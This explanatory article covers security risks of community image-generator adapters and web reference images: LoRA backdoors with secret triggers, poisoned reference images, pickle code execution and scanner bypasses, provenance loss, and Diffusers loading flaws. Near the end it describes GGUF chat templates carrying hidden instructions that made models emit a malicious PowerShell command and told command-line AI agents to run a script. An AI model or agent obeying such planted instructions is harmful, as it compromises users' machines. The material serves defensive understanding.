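# Security risks of community-made adapters and web-sourced reference images in image generation

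## How adapters and reference images enter an image generator

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Its core is a base model, a large neural network that a company or research group has trained on many captioned pictures. Users often add files made by strangers. They download adapters, small files that change what the base model produces without replacing it, from public sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. They also give the generator reference images from the open web so that it copies a face, a painting style or a layout. Either can contain something the user did not ask for. An adapter file may contain code that runs when the file is loaded, or weights with a hidden response to certain words, and a reference image may contain an alteration, too faint to see, that steers the output.

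### From prompt to picture

Most generators that people extend in this way are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it a little at a time until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, an open model that many community adapters build on, uses the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. "Latent" means that the model works on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder handles the compression with two networks. The encoder shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, and the decoder turns the grid back into a picture. Stable Diffusion represents a 512 by 512 pixel picture as a 64 by 64 grid.

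To train the model, developers take the grid of a captioned picture, add a random amount of noise, and give the result to a denoising network together with the caption. They then adjust the network's weights (the learned numbers inside it) so that its prediction of the added noise comes closer to the true noise. In symbols, training reduces the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise, z_t is the grid after noising to level t, c is the encoded caption and ε_θ is the network's prediction. Once training is over, making a picture takes four steps:

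1. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), looks up a list of numbers for each, its embedding, and converts these embeddings into text features.
2. The program fills a grid with random numbers.
3. The denoising network takes the grid and the text features and predicts the noise. The program removes part of it and repeats the step, usually dozens of times.
4. The decoder converts the finished grid into pixels in a single pass.

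The prompt acts on the picture in the third step, through layers that perform cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each position in the grid has a query Q, and each text token has a key K and a value V; d is the length of a query. The model computes queries by multiplying the grid's features by a weight matrix, and keys and values by multiplying the text features by two other weight matrices. The better a query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value is added at that position. Someone can therefore change the picture without changing the user's prompt, either by changing these matrices, as LoRA adapters commonly do, or by supplying extra keys and values, as image prompts often do.

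### What a LoRA adapter stores

The commonest kind of adapter is the LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed the method for language models, where ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new material) produced a full new copy of every weight for each task. They guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has a fairly simple structure, so that two thin matrices could express it. For one layer the formula is

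W' = W + aBA

W is the layer's original weight matrix, which stays fixed. B and A are the two small matrices learned during training, and a is a number that sets the strength of the change. If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The person who trains the adapter chooses r, which is called the rank.

A 768 by 768 layer has 589,824 weights. At rank 8, B holds 768 × 8 = 6,144 numbers and A holds another 6,144, so the adapter stores 12,288 numbers for this layer, about 2% of the original. Over a whole model, this saving makes adapter files small enough to share easily. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 2 to 200 megabytes.

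A small file can still have a large effect. The product BA is a 768 by 768 matrix, the same size as the layer's weight matrix, so the 12,288 numbers in A and B can shift all 589,824 weights. The rank limits only the pattern of the shift, since every row of BA is a weighted sum of the same eight rows of A. An adapter may alter the text encoder as well as the denoising network, which changes how the generator encodes the prompt.

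The strength a is usually the product of two numbers. vLLM, a program for serving models to many users, computes the change as lora_scale × (lora_alpha / r) × BA. The adapter's creator fixes lora_alpha and r when making the file, and the user picks lora_scale at each use. With lora_alpha at 16 and r at 8, a user who sets the scale to 0.7 applies BA at a strength of 1.4. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide for its Diffusers library, a scale of 0 leaves the base model unchanged and a scale of 1 applies the adapter in full. The scale can also go above 1, and one example in the guide starts at 1.5. Civitai's pages list a recommended scale for each LoRA.

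Those pages also list trigger words, which a user types into the prompt to call up what the adapter has learned. One cinematic-style adapter in Hugging Face's *Load adapters* guide responds to the made-up word "cnmt". Trigger words come from training methods such as DreamBooth, which, the guide explains, uses several pictures of a subject to tie that subject to a special word. Trigger words and scale factors are ordinary controls, but an adapter could be trained in the same way to respond to a word that its author never lists.

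Users often load several LoRAs at once, in which case their changes add up:

W' = W + a₁B₁A₁ + a₂B₂A₂

They can also save the sum as a new file, which is called merging. When the base model is part of the merge, the new file contains only W', without the separate B and A matrices. Diffusers can undo the merge while the model is still in memory, but only if a single LoRA was merged.

Two other add-ons circulate alongside LoRAs. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the textual-inversion embedding, a list of numbers that represents one made-up word. The embedding is learned from three to five pictures without changing any of the model's weights. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) presented ControlNet, a much larger add-on network that steers the layout of a picture using an edge map, a pose skeleton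 or a depth map. It also leaves the base model unchanged.

### How a picture becomes a prompt

Users want to show an image generator a picture when a particular face or brushstroke is hard to describe in words. IP-Adapter lets them do this with models that originally accepted only text. It has about 22 million parameters, compared with 860 million in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and leaves the base model's weights unchanged (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *IP-Adapter*). *Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) divides the adapter's operation into two stages.

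The first step is extraction, in which an image encoder, a network that someone else has already trained, turns the reference image into a list of numbers. Ye and colleagues used CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures to give similar numbers to pictures with similar content. The original version keeps a single list for the whole picture. Later variants keep one for each patch, and some portrait versions add the output of a face-recognition network.

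The second stage is injection. In the original design a small projection network converts the encoder's output into four feature vectors, each as long as the text feature of one token. IP-Adapter then places a new cross-attention layer next to every existing one. The new layer uses the same queries but has its own matrices for keys and values, and the model adds the two results:

Z_new = Attention(Q, K_text, V_text) + Attention(Q, K_image, V_image)

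A weight on the second term lets the user decide how far the picture should count against the words.

The denoising network therefore receives only the encoder's summary of the reference image, never its pixels, and follows that summary even where a person would describe the picture quite differently. An attacker can exploit this mismatch with an adversarial example, an input changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to mislead a network.

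Newer models have moved away from the separate add-on. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that accepts reference images natively. Its autoencoder compresses the reference image into tokens, the model appends these to the tokens of the image it is generating, and one transformer processes both. The LoRA formula applies to such models unchanged, but findings from experiments on IP-Adapter are harder to apply because the reference image enters through a different network and in much finer detail.

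A reference image can also enter earlier, as training material. Someone who wants a LoRA of a certain character or style collects pictures of it, often from the web, and trains on them. This matters for security because training pictures change B and A, and so affect everyone who later loads the adapter, for as long as copies circulate. Those people normally receive the weights without the pictures. A picture supplied as a prompt affects the outputs of that session and changes no weights, and the user can look at it again or try another.

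### The parties and the supply chain

Several people handle an adapter or a reference image before it contributes to an output, and they know very different things about it.

| Party | Role | What the party can see |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Trains an adapter, or makes and posts a picture | The training pictures, the settings, and any deliberate alteration |
| Hosting platform | Stores files and offers them to the public | The file, its description and its preview images, but not the training |
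| User | Picks a file and generates pictures with it | Previews, ratings, download counts, trigger words and a suggested scale; the weights only as unlabelled numbers |
| Remixer | Merges files and uploads the result | The files that went into the merge and the proportions, but not how their authors trained them |
| Operator of a hosted service | Runs a generator on its own computers for others | Prompts, uploaded reference images and outputs, but not where a picture came from |

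The platform seems best placed to catch a bad file because it holds every upload. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen and colleagues argue that Civitai and Liblib, a similar site, mainly check visible content such as preview images and text, and lack tools to search the weights for malicious behaviour. This is an outside assessment, since the platforms don't disclose the details of their systems, but the team also uploaded its own poisoned LoRAs to both sites, and neither site detected them.

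Researchers call this arrangement a supply chain, by analogy with software, where a program depends on other people's packages, which depend on further packages. Suppose one person trains a watercolour adapter, and another merges it with somebody else's character adapter and uploads the result. A customer of a hosted service then uses the merged adapter and adds a painting from an image search as a reference. The resulting picture depends on the developers of the base model, the image encoder and IP-Adapter, on the two adapter authors, on the person who merged their adapters, on the service's operator, and on whoever posted that copy of the painting. The customer may know the names of one or two of them. A fault that enters at any link can pass to everything downstream, and there are many links. Chen and colleagues cite a case study by Runpod, a cloud-computing vendor, that put the number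 of LoRAs trained on Civitai at 868,069 a month.

### Kinds of attack and kinds of harm

Poisoning means altering training data or weights so that the resulting model misbehaves in a way the attacker has chosen. Sometimes the model misbehaves on every prompt. If it misbehaves only under a particular condition, it has a backdoor, and whatever activates the backdoor is the trigger, which can be a word, an image or another adapter loaded at the same time. Adapter pages also list "trigger words", but these are advertised controls, while a backdoor's trigger may be a secret string or an everyday word whose effect nobody has announced.

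The usual measure of such an attack is the attack success rate, the share of test outputs that show the attacker's intended result. If 180 of 200 pictures generated with the trigger show the attacker's logo, the rate is 90%. Testers also need to report how often the logo appears without the trigger, because a backdoor that fires at random will soon attract complaints. The success rate depends on the test settings (a low scale factor weakens both an adapter's hidden behaviour and its advertised one) and on who or what judges the pictures. It doesn't measure how many people will load the file.

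The harm takes four forms, the most direct of which is a compromised computer. Some file formats allow code to run when a program loads the weights, even if the program never generates an image. That code can do anything the user's account can do.

The second risk is unwanted or illegal pictures. For example, an adapter for a popular cartoon character may produce sexual images of the character when a certain string appears in the prompt. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who keeps that string secret and uses other people's models to make illicit material. An altered reference image can also make the generator produce such pictures for a user who doesn't want them.

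Covert advertising and propaganda work best when they go unnoticed. An adapter might insert a brand whenever the prompt mentions a drink, or give a heroic figure a particular politician's face. Each picture looks like a reasonable response to the prompt, so the user has little reason to suspect the adapter and may well publish the picture.

A malicious reference image can damage the reputation of the company that runs the generator. *Mind the Trojan Horse* describes a scenario in which users download what seems to be an ordinary painting, submit it to a hosted generator and get nudity back. Chen and colleagues point out that the users have no reason to suspect the painting and will probably blame the company for a biased model. Filtering the outputs doesn't fully solve the company's problem, because customers who see a notice that the system blocked an obscene picture still learn that the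 system made one.

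## Why the source and contents of a shared adapter are hard to check

*Customization under Fire* (Chen et al.) notes that people usually choose an adapter by the previews, ratings and download counts on its page. All of these can be accurate even if the adapter also responds to a secret word, because none of them comes from examining the weights.

### What the download page shows

Civitai's developer documentation page *Model versions* describes the record behind each listing. The record's main items come from different sources, and each can fail to reveal a hidden response for a different reason.

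| Item | Where it comes from | Why it can miss a hidden response |
|---|---|---|
| Preview pictures | Usually the author | The author chooses the prompts and the pictures |
| Description, trigger words, base model | The author | The author can leave out a word or a subject |
| Download count | The platform's tally | People download a file before they have tried it |
| Thumbs-up count | Other users | They judge the advertised function and have no reason to type the secret word |
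| Virus and pickle scan results | The platform's scanners | The scanners look for harmful code |
| File hashes | A calculation on the file's contents | A hash identifies a file without describing its effect |

The example record in the documentation is for a popular base model, which Civitai lists in the same format as adapters. It shows 215,627 downloads and 13,828 thumbs-ups, but the fields for the version's description, trigger words and training details are empty. A Hugging Face page can give just as little information. One page for a FLUX.1 adapter has a one-line description naming the program that trained it, a meaningless eight-letter trigger word, a sample prompt containing only that word, and a count of 17 downloads in the past month.

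Preview pictures are weak evidence that an adapter is safe, because they cover very few of the prompts that users will type. LoRAs trained through Civitai's own service get three preview pictures each, according to RunPod, which supplies the computers. If a backdoor responds to an everyday word that occurs in one prompt in a hundred, three previews made from random prompts would have only about a 3% chance (1 − 0.99³) of revealing it. If the trigger is instead a secret string of eight lower-case letters, nobody is likely to type it by accident, since there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, such strings. An attacker who makes the previews by hand can also leave out any picture that looks wrong.

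Trigger words are only as informative as the adapter's author makes them. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) analysed the trigger words of Civitai adapters in four categories, including celebrities and games, and found that their quality varied considerably. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) isolates the effect of the trigger word in an experiment with adapters of 19 real and 10 synthetic identities, trained for two families of base model. Each adapter had two versions, trained with the same pictures and settings, one with a readable trigger that gave away the identity and the other with an opaque string of letters and digits. The researchers made all 58 adapters with opaque triggers themselves, so the experiment shows what an author can conceal but does not measure how often authors do so.

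### What the platforms check

Civitai stores the results of two scans with each file, one for viruses and one for pickle, a weight format that can run code when a program loads it. Civitai's *ModelClamScan* documents a routine that scans a model file with the virus scanner ClamAV. Civitai's *ModelParseMetadata* documents a routine that reads the header of a safetensors file, where training software may have recorded its settings. Safetensors files are designed to hold only numbers and metadata. A backdoor in such a file consists of ordinary weight values, so a virus scanner has nothing to recognise.

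Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone changes the repository, and warns visitors if a file appears unsafe. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* notes that a file without a result may still be in the queue, or the scan may have failed. Hugging Face also documents a pickle scan and scanners from two security firms, Protect AI and JFrog. According to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, its scanners flag models that execute code while loading, and a second system then decides whether the code is malicious. JFrog lists nine file types that its product can scan for malicious code, including PyTorch and pickle but not safetensors. JFrog and Hugging Face sometimes reach different verdicts, so a model may carry a warning from only one of them.

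Moderators look at the visible part of a listing. Civitai gives each version a rating for mature content and filters previews by what the viewer has chosen to see. Chen and colleagues report in *Customization under Fire* that automated scanners and human reviewers on both Civitai and Liblib examine the previews that come with a LoRA. They add that such platforms may also look for simple re-uploads of popular models, but do not explain how the matching works.

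Civitai's duplicate matching is better documented. Civitai's *ModelHash* describes a routine that calculates several hashes for a file. A hash is a short string computed from the file's contents, and with a strong method such as SHA256, two different files will in practice never share one. Anyone can submit a hash to Civitai and get back the matching listing, and a program can look up up to 10,000 at a time. People can therefore recognise a known bad file under any name, but only if its contents are unchanged. Merging it with another adapter or saving it at a lower numerical precision produces a file with a new hash.

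Identity checks cover few uploaders. Hugging Face verifies some organisations, and Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* treats this status as a sign that a model comes from a trusted source. Verification can confirm that a company controls an account, but it does little to identify a hobbyist who publishes an adapter under a pseudonym. Cryptographic signatures can tie a file more firmly to an account, but they also do little to show who is behind a pseudonym.

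None of these checks examines how the weights make a model behave, and stricter checks of the same kind would not either. Arc en Ciel, a smaller host, states on its *trust* page that every weight file it currently delivers is in a non-pickle format and has passed a structural check, and that older pickle files stay blocked pending review. These measures protect well against harmful code, but they would not catch a backdoored safetensors file, because its structure is valid.

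Platforms would also find it hard to test how an adapter behaves. The training pictures would be the most useful evidence, but *LoRAShield* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that platforms don't have them, since adapter creators often keep them private. The same team used Civitai's own generation service to make harmful pictures with adapters whose creators had meant no harm. An adapter without a backdoor can therefore still produce pictures that its creator and the platform would reject, depending on the prompt and what else the user loads. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) adds that when an adapter is suspected of producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), generating a sample to test it may be a crime.

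The number of files also makes checking hard, though nobody outside the platforms knows it well. In a promotional case study, RunPod quotes an unnamed Civitai engineer who gave a figure of 868,069 LoRAs in one month, or about 20 a minute. That figure counts LoRAs that users trained, many of which may never have appeared on the public site. The dataset for *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, which was meant to cover the whole site, contained about 87,000 models in total. The two figures come from different times, so the comparison is loose, but they suggest that users train far more LoRAs each month than they publish. On Liblib, Chen and colleagues counted 261 new LoRAs for the ageing Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone in the month to August 2025.

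### What surveys of the repositories have found

If platforms don't examine how adapters behave, much depends on what adapter authors disclose. Africa and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, collected descriptions and file metadata for 63,288 image LoRAs on one large platform. They could identify the base model family in 98.1% of cases and read the rank from the weight file in 91.5%. Information about training was much less complete, and depended largely on the program used to make the adapter. One popular program, used for 21% of the adapters, writes a detailed header with the training settings, facts about the training images, and how often each caption and trigger word occurred. Another, used for 45%, records only the base model, the number of training steps and one trigger word.

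The survey also suggests that research on these repositories can become outdated quickly. FLUX models were the base for 68.7% of the adapters, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for only 4%. A year earlier, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base in the Civitai data of *What Lurks Within?*, and the researchers chose their test adapters accordingly.

Africa and colleagues searched the detailed headers for training choices that a backdoor might involve. Among 13,224 adapters, 12.4% used a rare trigger word and 1.6% used regularisation, a technique that keeps the model's normal behaviour intact when the trigger is absent. Only 22 adapters combined the two. The team concludes that this overt form of backdoor is rare in its sample. The 22 may all be harmless, because people who train an adapter on their own dog or face also use rare trigger words and regularisation. The search could also have missed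 backdoors, because an attacker controls what the header contains and most of the 63,288 adapters had no detailed header to examine.

Documentation is sparse for other kinds of model too. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) reports an analysis by Pepe and colleagues of 159,000 models on Hugging Face. Only 14% came with a disclosure of the training datasets, 18% with any information about bias and 32% with a licence. The sample was not specific to image adapters, so the percentages for them may differ.

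A completed field can also be wrong. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined six public adapters listed for the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One had almost no effect, changing accuracy by less than half a percentage point on every benchmark tested. Another belonged to a different base model. Of four other adapters listed for a Mistral language model, two belonged to a different minor version. Ten text adapters are too few to show how common these problems are in image repositories. The audit also detected wrong base models by comparing the name in the adapter's metadata with the expected one, which would fail if the name in the metadata were false.

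The pages for adapters of real people often made their purpose obvious. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) identified almost 35,000 public models intended to depict identifiable people, most of them on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and the study found no sign that any of the subjects had consented. Many listings hinted at sexual use, although the platforms' terms forbade it. Moderators could find many of these files without analysing the weights, because they had tags such as "Celebrity" or titles containing the person's name.

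The same openness made the study by Hawkins and colleagues possible. They classified 15,349 models by hand, 10,191 on Civitai and 5,158 on Hugging Face. For ethical reasons, they relied on names and descriptions and generated no images. They would have missed a model with an uninformative name, so their totals are best read as a minimum.

### How an adapter loses its history

Even a well-documented adapter may lose its documentation when someone merges it with another. The merge adds the two adapters' changes to each weight into a single number, which doesn't show what each adapter contributed. An increase of 0.03, for example, could be 0.01 from the first and 0.02 from the second, or 0.05 and −0.02. The uploader can name the original adapters in the description, but Civitai's version record has a field for the base model and none for merged adapters.

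Hugging Face has a field for a model's parent, but *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing model ancestry, describes the field as optional, unverified and often absent. The site had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. In an earlier study that the paper cites, Horwitz and colleagues found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models there and had to fill in some of the missing links by hand.

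Even when uploaders declare a parent model, information is lost from one generation to the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees from the metadata of 1.86 million Hugging Face models. Descendants tended to have shorter descriptions than their parents and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences also drifted from restrictive commercial terms towards more permissive ones or towards copyleft, which requires derived works to stay open. The original author's warnings or conditions may therefore never reach someone who downloads a later version. Since the trees depend on declared links, the results describe the better-documented part of the site.

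Renaming an adapter can remove the remaining clues to its contents. In May 2025 Civitai banned models that depict real people, citing pressure from payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that the site later deleted at least 50,000 of these models, but users had already organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, where uploaders had given them names such as "LORA" or "Test model". A visitor to one of these pages could not tell whom the model depicted, and a search for the celebrity's name would not lead to it.

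The reporter could identify the copies because the two researchers had kept a list of the deleted models with each file's name, old address and SHA256 hash, and because the people saving the models had built their own index. Civitai's public records would have been of limited use, because when moderators archive a model, its record loses the file entries, which contain the hashes. The hashes worked only because the uploaders had left the files unchanged. If they had first merged each model with a style adapter, none of the 5,000 copies would have matched anything on the list.

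Weights do keep some traces of the models they came from. *modelDNA* cites at least ten papers from 2024 to 2026 that found signs of a model's parent after further training, merging or compression. Its own tool samples the weights and estimates the proportions of known models in a mix. Such a tool relies on a reference collection, so it can't identify a parent that isn't in the collection, such as an obscure adapter that its author has since deleted. Even a match wouldn't show whether the parent had a backdoor.

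### Two cases of falsified popularity

With so little information, a user may reasonably assume that a file with many downloads is safe, because someone would have complained by now if it weren't. Two campaigns in 2026 exploited this kind of trust, though neither distributed an image adapter.

The first imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released in April for finding personal information in text. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer identified a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter as malicious. The attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, according to The Hacker News (2026), and instructed users to run a script. On Windows the script fetched a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and other information. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer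 considered these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", as Infosecurity Magazine reported, so they can't be used to estimate the number of victims. Hugging Face disabled the repository, and further analysis revealed six more with a similar script.

The second campaign was larger. In November 2026 JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages that run demonstrations of AI models) linked to 1,559 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. The pages advertised cheats and automation tools for the game Roblox and led visitors to a program that stole their passwords. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes the campaign. The GitHub accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars, which are similar to likes, or roughly 200 per repository. On Hugging Face, 175 accounts held all the Spaces. Most had registered the year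 before, so checking an account's age would have revealed nothing suspicious. The attackers seem to have expected each batch of pages to last only a couple of days, and had the next one ready.

Complaints from users are a slow defence against an operation like this. A counter can reach six figures before anybody examines the file, and the attackers may abandon the page once somebody does. An image adapter on Hugging Face has the same download and like counters as the false Privacy Filter, so high counts are no better reason to trust it. The two cases provide no evidence about Civitai or Liblib, whose counters may be easier or harder to inflate. Users would also be slower to complain about a hidden image backdoor than about password-stealing malware, since most would never trigger the backdoor.

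The attackers could copy OpenAI's description but not its account name, so anyone who knew that the real model was at openai/privacy-filter could have spotted the fake. Users can rarely check community adapters this way, because a style or a cartoon character has no official account. In *Customization under Fire*, Chen and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this by choosing a highly ranked paid LoRA and releasing a poisoned look-alike as the free version.

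## How a downloaded add-on can run code on the user's computer

The fake Privacy Filter harmed only people who followed its instructions and ran a script. Other downloads can run code as soon as a program opens them. Whether a download can do this depends on its file format, the other files in its repository and the program that loads it.

### Why loading a pickle can run code

Pickle is the Python language's general-purpose format for saving objects. PyTorch, the software library behind most open image generators, long used it for model weights, and many files ending in .bin, .pt or .ckpt still contain a pickle. The file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, which Python carries out in order:

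1. One instruction names a function, and Python imports it.
2. Further instructions supply the function's inputs.
3. Another instruction makes Python call the function, and the result becomes part of the object.

An ordinary weight file uses these steps to call PyTorch's own functions for assembling matrices. The format also allows calls to any other function, including one that starts a command on the operating system. Python makes the call during loading, so an attacker's command runs before the user generates an image. The same file can also contain working weights, so the adapter performs as advertised and the user notices nothing.

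*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository called test-lora-weights with two such files. One had the name that Hugging Face's Diffusers library uses by default for LoRA weights in pickle form. When Ali loaded the files in a controlled environment, the files ran commands that identify the user and the machine, read the computer's list of accounts, and collected environment variables, where developers often keep passwords for online services. They also connected to four outside addresses. The repository's name suggests a test, and Ali doesn't report any victims, but anyone who loaded the files in the same way would have run the same commands.

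PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, made this attack harder. By default, it calls only functions on a short approved list when it loads a pickle. Earlier versions offered this restriction as an option, but a flaw (CVE-2025-32434) let crafted files run code despite it. Programs can still turn the restriction off, and some do to open older files.

### How scanners inspect a pickle, and how they fail

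A scanner can inspect a pickle without running its instructions. It reads through them, notes every function the file would import, and compares the names with a list of dangerous ones. Picklescan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face uses, works this way. It raises a warning for a function that starts system commands, but it accepts PyTorch's matrix functions.

No list of dangerous functions is complete, because Python and its add-on packages contain many thousands of functions, and some with harmless names can run others. A scanner that accepted only known safe functions would avoid this problem, but it would also flag legitimate models with unusual contents.

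Scanners can also fail because they read a file differently from the program that later loads it. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that exploited this difference. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the models opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can send commands. The attackers put the harmful instructions at the start of the pickle and damaged the part after them. Python runs each instruction as it reaches it, so the connection opened before loading stopped with an error. Picklescan was designed for intact files and failed to flag the danger.

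Picklescan's developers fixed that problem, but JFrog later found three more ways to bypass the tool. In one, a wrong checksum in the archive containing the pickle made Picklescan abandon the scan, but PyTorch ignored the error and loaded the file. The developers fixed all three in 2025.

A case from March 2026 shows that scanners can also miss a file that contains little besides malicious code. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that was presented as a language model but contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle, which opened a reverse shell to a rented server in Singapore. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either returned "No issue" or not yet scanned the file.

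The file's size alone should have aroused suspicion. The smallest Qwen2 model has about half a billion weights, which take up roughly a gigabyte at two bytes each, about 100,000 times the size of this file. A size check would do little against a poisoned LoRA, however, because a few extra kilobytes don't stand out in a 100-megabyte file.

Users may download files despite a correct warning. Hugging Face had already flagged the test-lora-weights repository as unsafe when Ali reported it on 5 May 2026, but anyone could still download the files.

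### What a safetensors file contains

Hugging Face developed safetensors so that programs could load weights without carrying out instructions. A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is a piece of structured text that lists every matrix in the file, with its name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file holds the numbers themselves. For one layer of the rank-8 LoRA described earlier, the header could look like this:

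```
{"layer1.lora_A": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [8, 768],
                   "data_offsets": [0, 12288]},
 "layer1.lora_B": {"dtype": "F16", "shape": [768, 8],
                   "data_offsets": [12288, 24576]}}
```

F16 means each number takes two bytes, so the 6,144 numbers of the A matrix need 12,288 bytes, which matches the stated positions. The loader makes this calculation for every matrix, and it also rejects a file if matrices overlap, have gaps between them or are followed by extra bytes. It treats any metadata in the header only as text.

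The safetensors format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a correctly written loader has nothing to execute. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the safetensors library in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code. The format is a much stronger protection than a scan because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

The protection covers only the loading of that one file. The loader checks the number and position of the values in the file, but not their effect on the model, so a backdoored LoRA loads normally. The format also doesn't protect against other files in the same repository, or against a program that runs code from those files.

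### The GGUF files of November 2026

Other weight formats also avoid executable instructions but are less strict about extra data. GGUF is a common format for running language models on personal computers, and people also use it for compressed image generators. In November 2026 a researcher named Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers appended a Windows program to GGUF files, after the weights.

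The appended program did not run by itself, because the software that runs such models stops reading before it reaches the program. A GGUF header lists the blocks of weights and their positions, and the software stops after the last block. Windows would run the program only if somebody extracted it from the model file and started it.

The attackers tried to get users to do this through the chat template, text in the header that determines how the software arranges a conversation before passing it to the model. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* had already shown that a template can carry hidden instructions. Here, the added instruction made the model begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. The command looked like a technical fix, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article on the Hong Kong site HK01. A user who ran it would extract the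 program from the downloaded model and start it.

The program could then steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes, take screenshots and watch through the webcam. It also used idle computers to mine the cryptocurrency Monero.

Press accounts disagree on how infection happened. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Japanese news article, says the malware ran once an application had read the new template. iXBT reports that chatting with the model did not infect the computer. iXBT's account fits the mechanism better, since a command in a reply is only text until someone runs it. In 2024, however, a flaw in another program, llama-cpp-python (CVE-2024-34359), allowed a template in a GGUF file to run code when the model loaded.

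The attackers also waited before launching the attack. HeadTopics reports that they uploaded the two models on 14 and 16 November with the Windows program already inside, and changed the template on 26 November. HK01 describes the first versions as clean. On either account, people who tried the models in the first ten days would have seen normal replies, and their reports would not have covered the later version.

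HK01 reports that the five repositories had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November, and 2,807 times by the time Hugging Face had removed them all two days later. These figures don't show how many people ran the command. The other three repositories had no appended program. Their templates tried to make AI agents with command-line access download and run a script. If the agent could run commands without asking, this would need no action from the user. Düzgün could not determine what the script did.

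An image generator doesn't write replies, so a LoRA could not deliver a PowerShell command in this way. The safetensors format also rules out appended data, as HK01 notes, but models in that format still rely on separate files for settings. An image generator's repository can include Python code among those files.

### The Diffusers flaws of 2026

Diffusers is a Python library for running image generators, with about 7 million downloads a month. Its `DiffusionPipeline.from_pretrained` function can load a complete generator from a Hugging Face repository. It reads a configuration file that lists the generator's parts, such as the text encoder and the denoising network, and loads each one. Most repositories use code already in Diffusers, but some include their own Python files. To protect users from unreviewed code, Diffusers loads these files only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option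 to True.

In 2026 researchers found several ways to make Diffusers run such files with the option off. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces all of them to one design error. Diffusers checked for custom code while downloading the repository but imported the code in a later step. If that step found a Python file that the check had missed, the file ran without the user's permission.

| Flaw | What the user loaded | Why the check missed the code |
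|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | A crafted repository, with default settings | The check saw no request for custom code, but the later step looked for a file called None.py |
| CVE-2026-45804 | A repository that changed during the download | The check read the old configuration, and the later step read the new one |
| CVE-2026-44513, first route | A model from one repository with custom pipeline code from another | The check searched the file list of the wrong repository |
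| CVE-2026-44513, second route | A model from a local folder with custom pipeline code from Hugging Face | Loading from a folder skipped the download step, and the check with it |
| CVE-2026-44513, third route | A model from a local folder that contained custom component code | Loading from a folder skipped the check |

CVE-2026-44827 was the easiest to exploit. Because of a programming mistake, the software looked for a file called `None.py` when the user hadn't asked for custom code. Python represented the missing file name as `None`, and a later step added ".py" to it. GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026), a copy of the advisory, explains that an ordinary loading call was enough to trigger the flaw and that the generator worked normally afterwards. The configuration file could look standard, so the extra file was the only visible clue.

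OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), Hugging Face's advisory for CVE-2026-44513, lists the three routes in the table. Two required the user to request custom pipeline code. The third worked when the user loaded a local folder with an ordinary call. This matters because some users download a repository first to inspect it and may think loading the local copy is safer.

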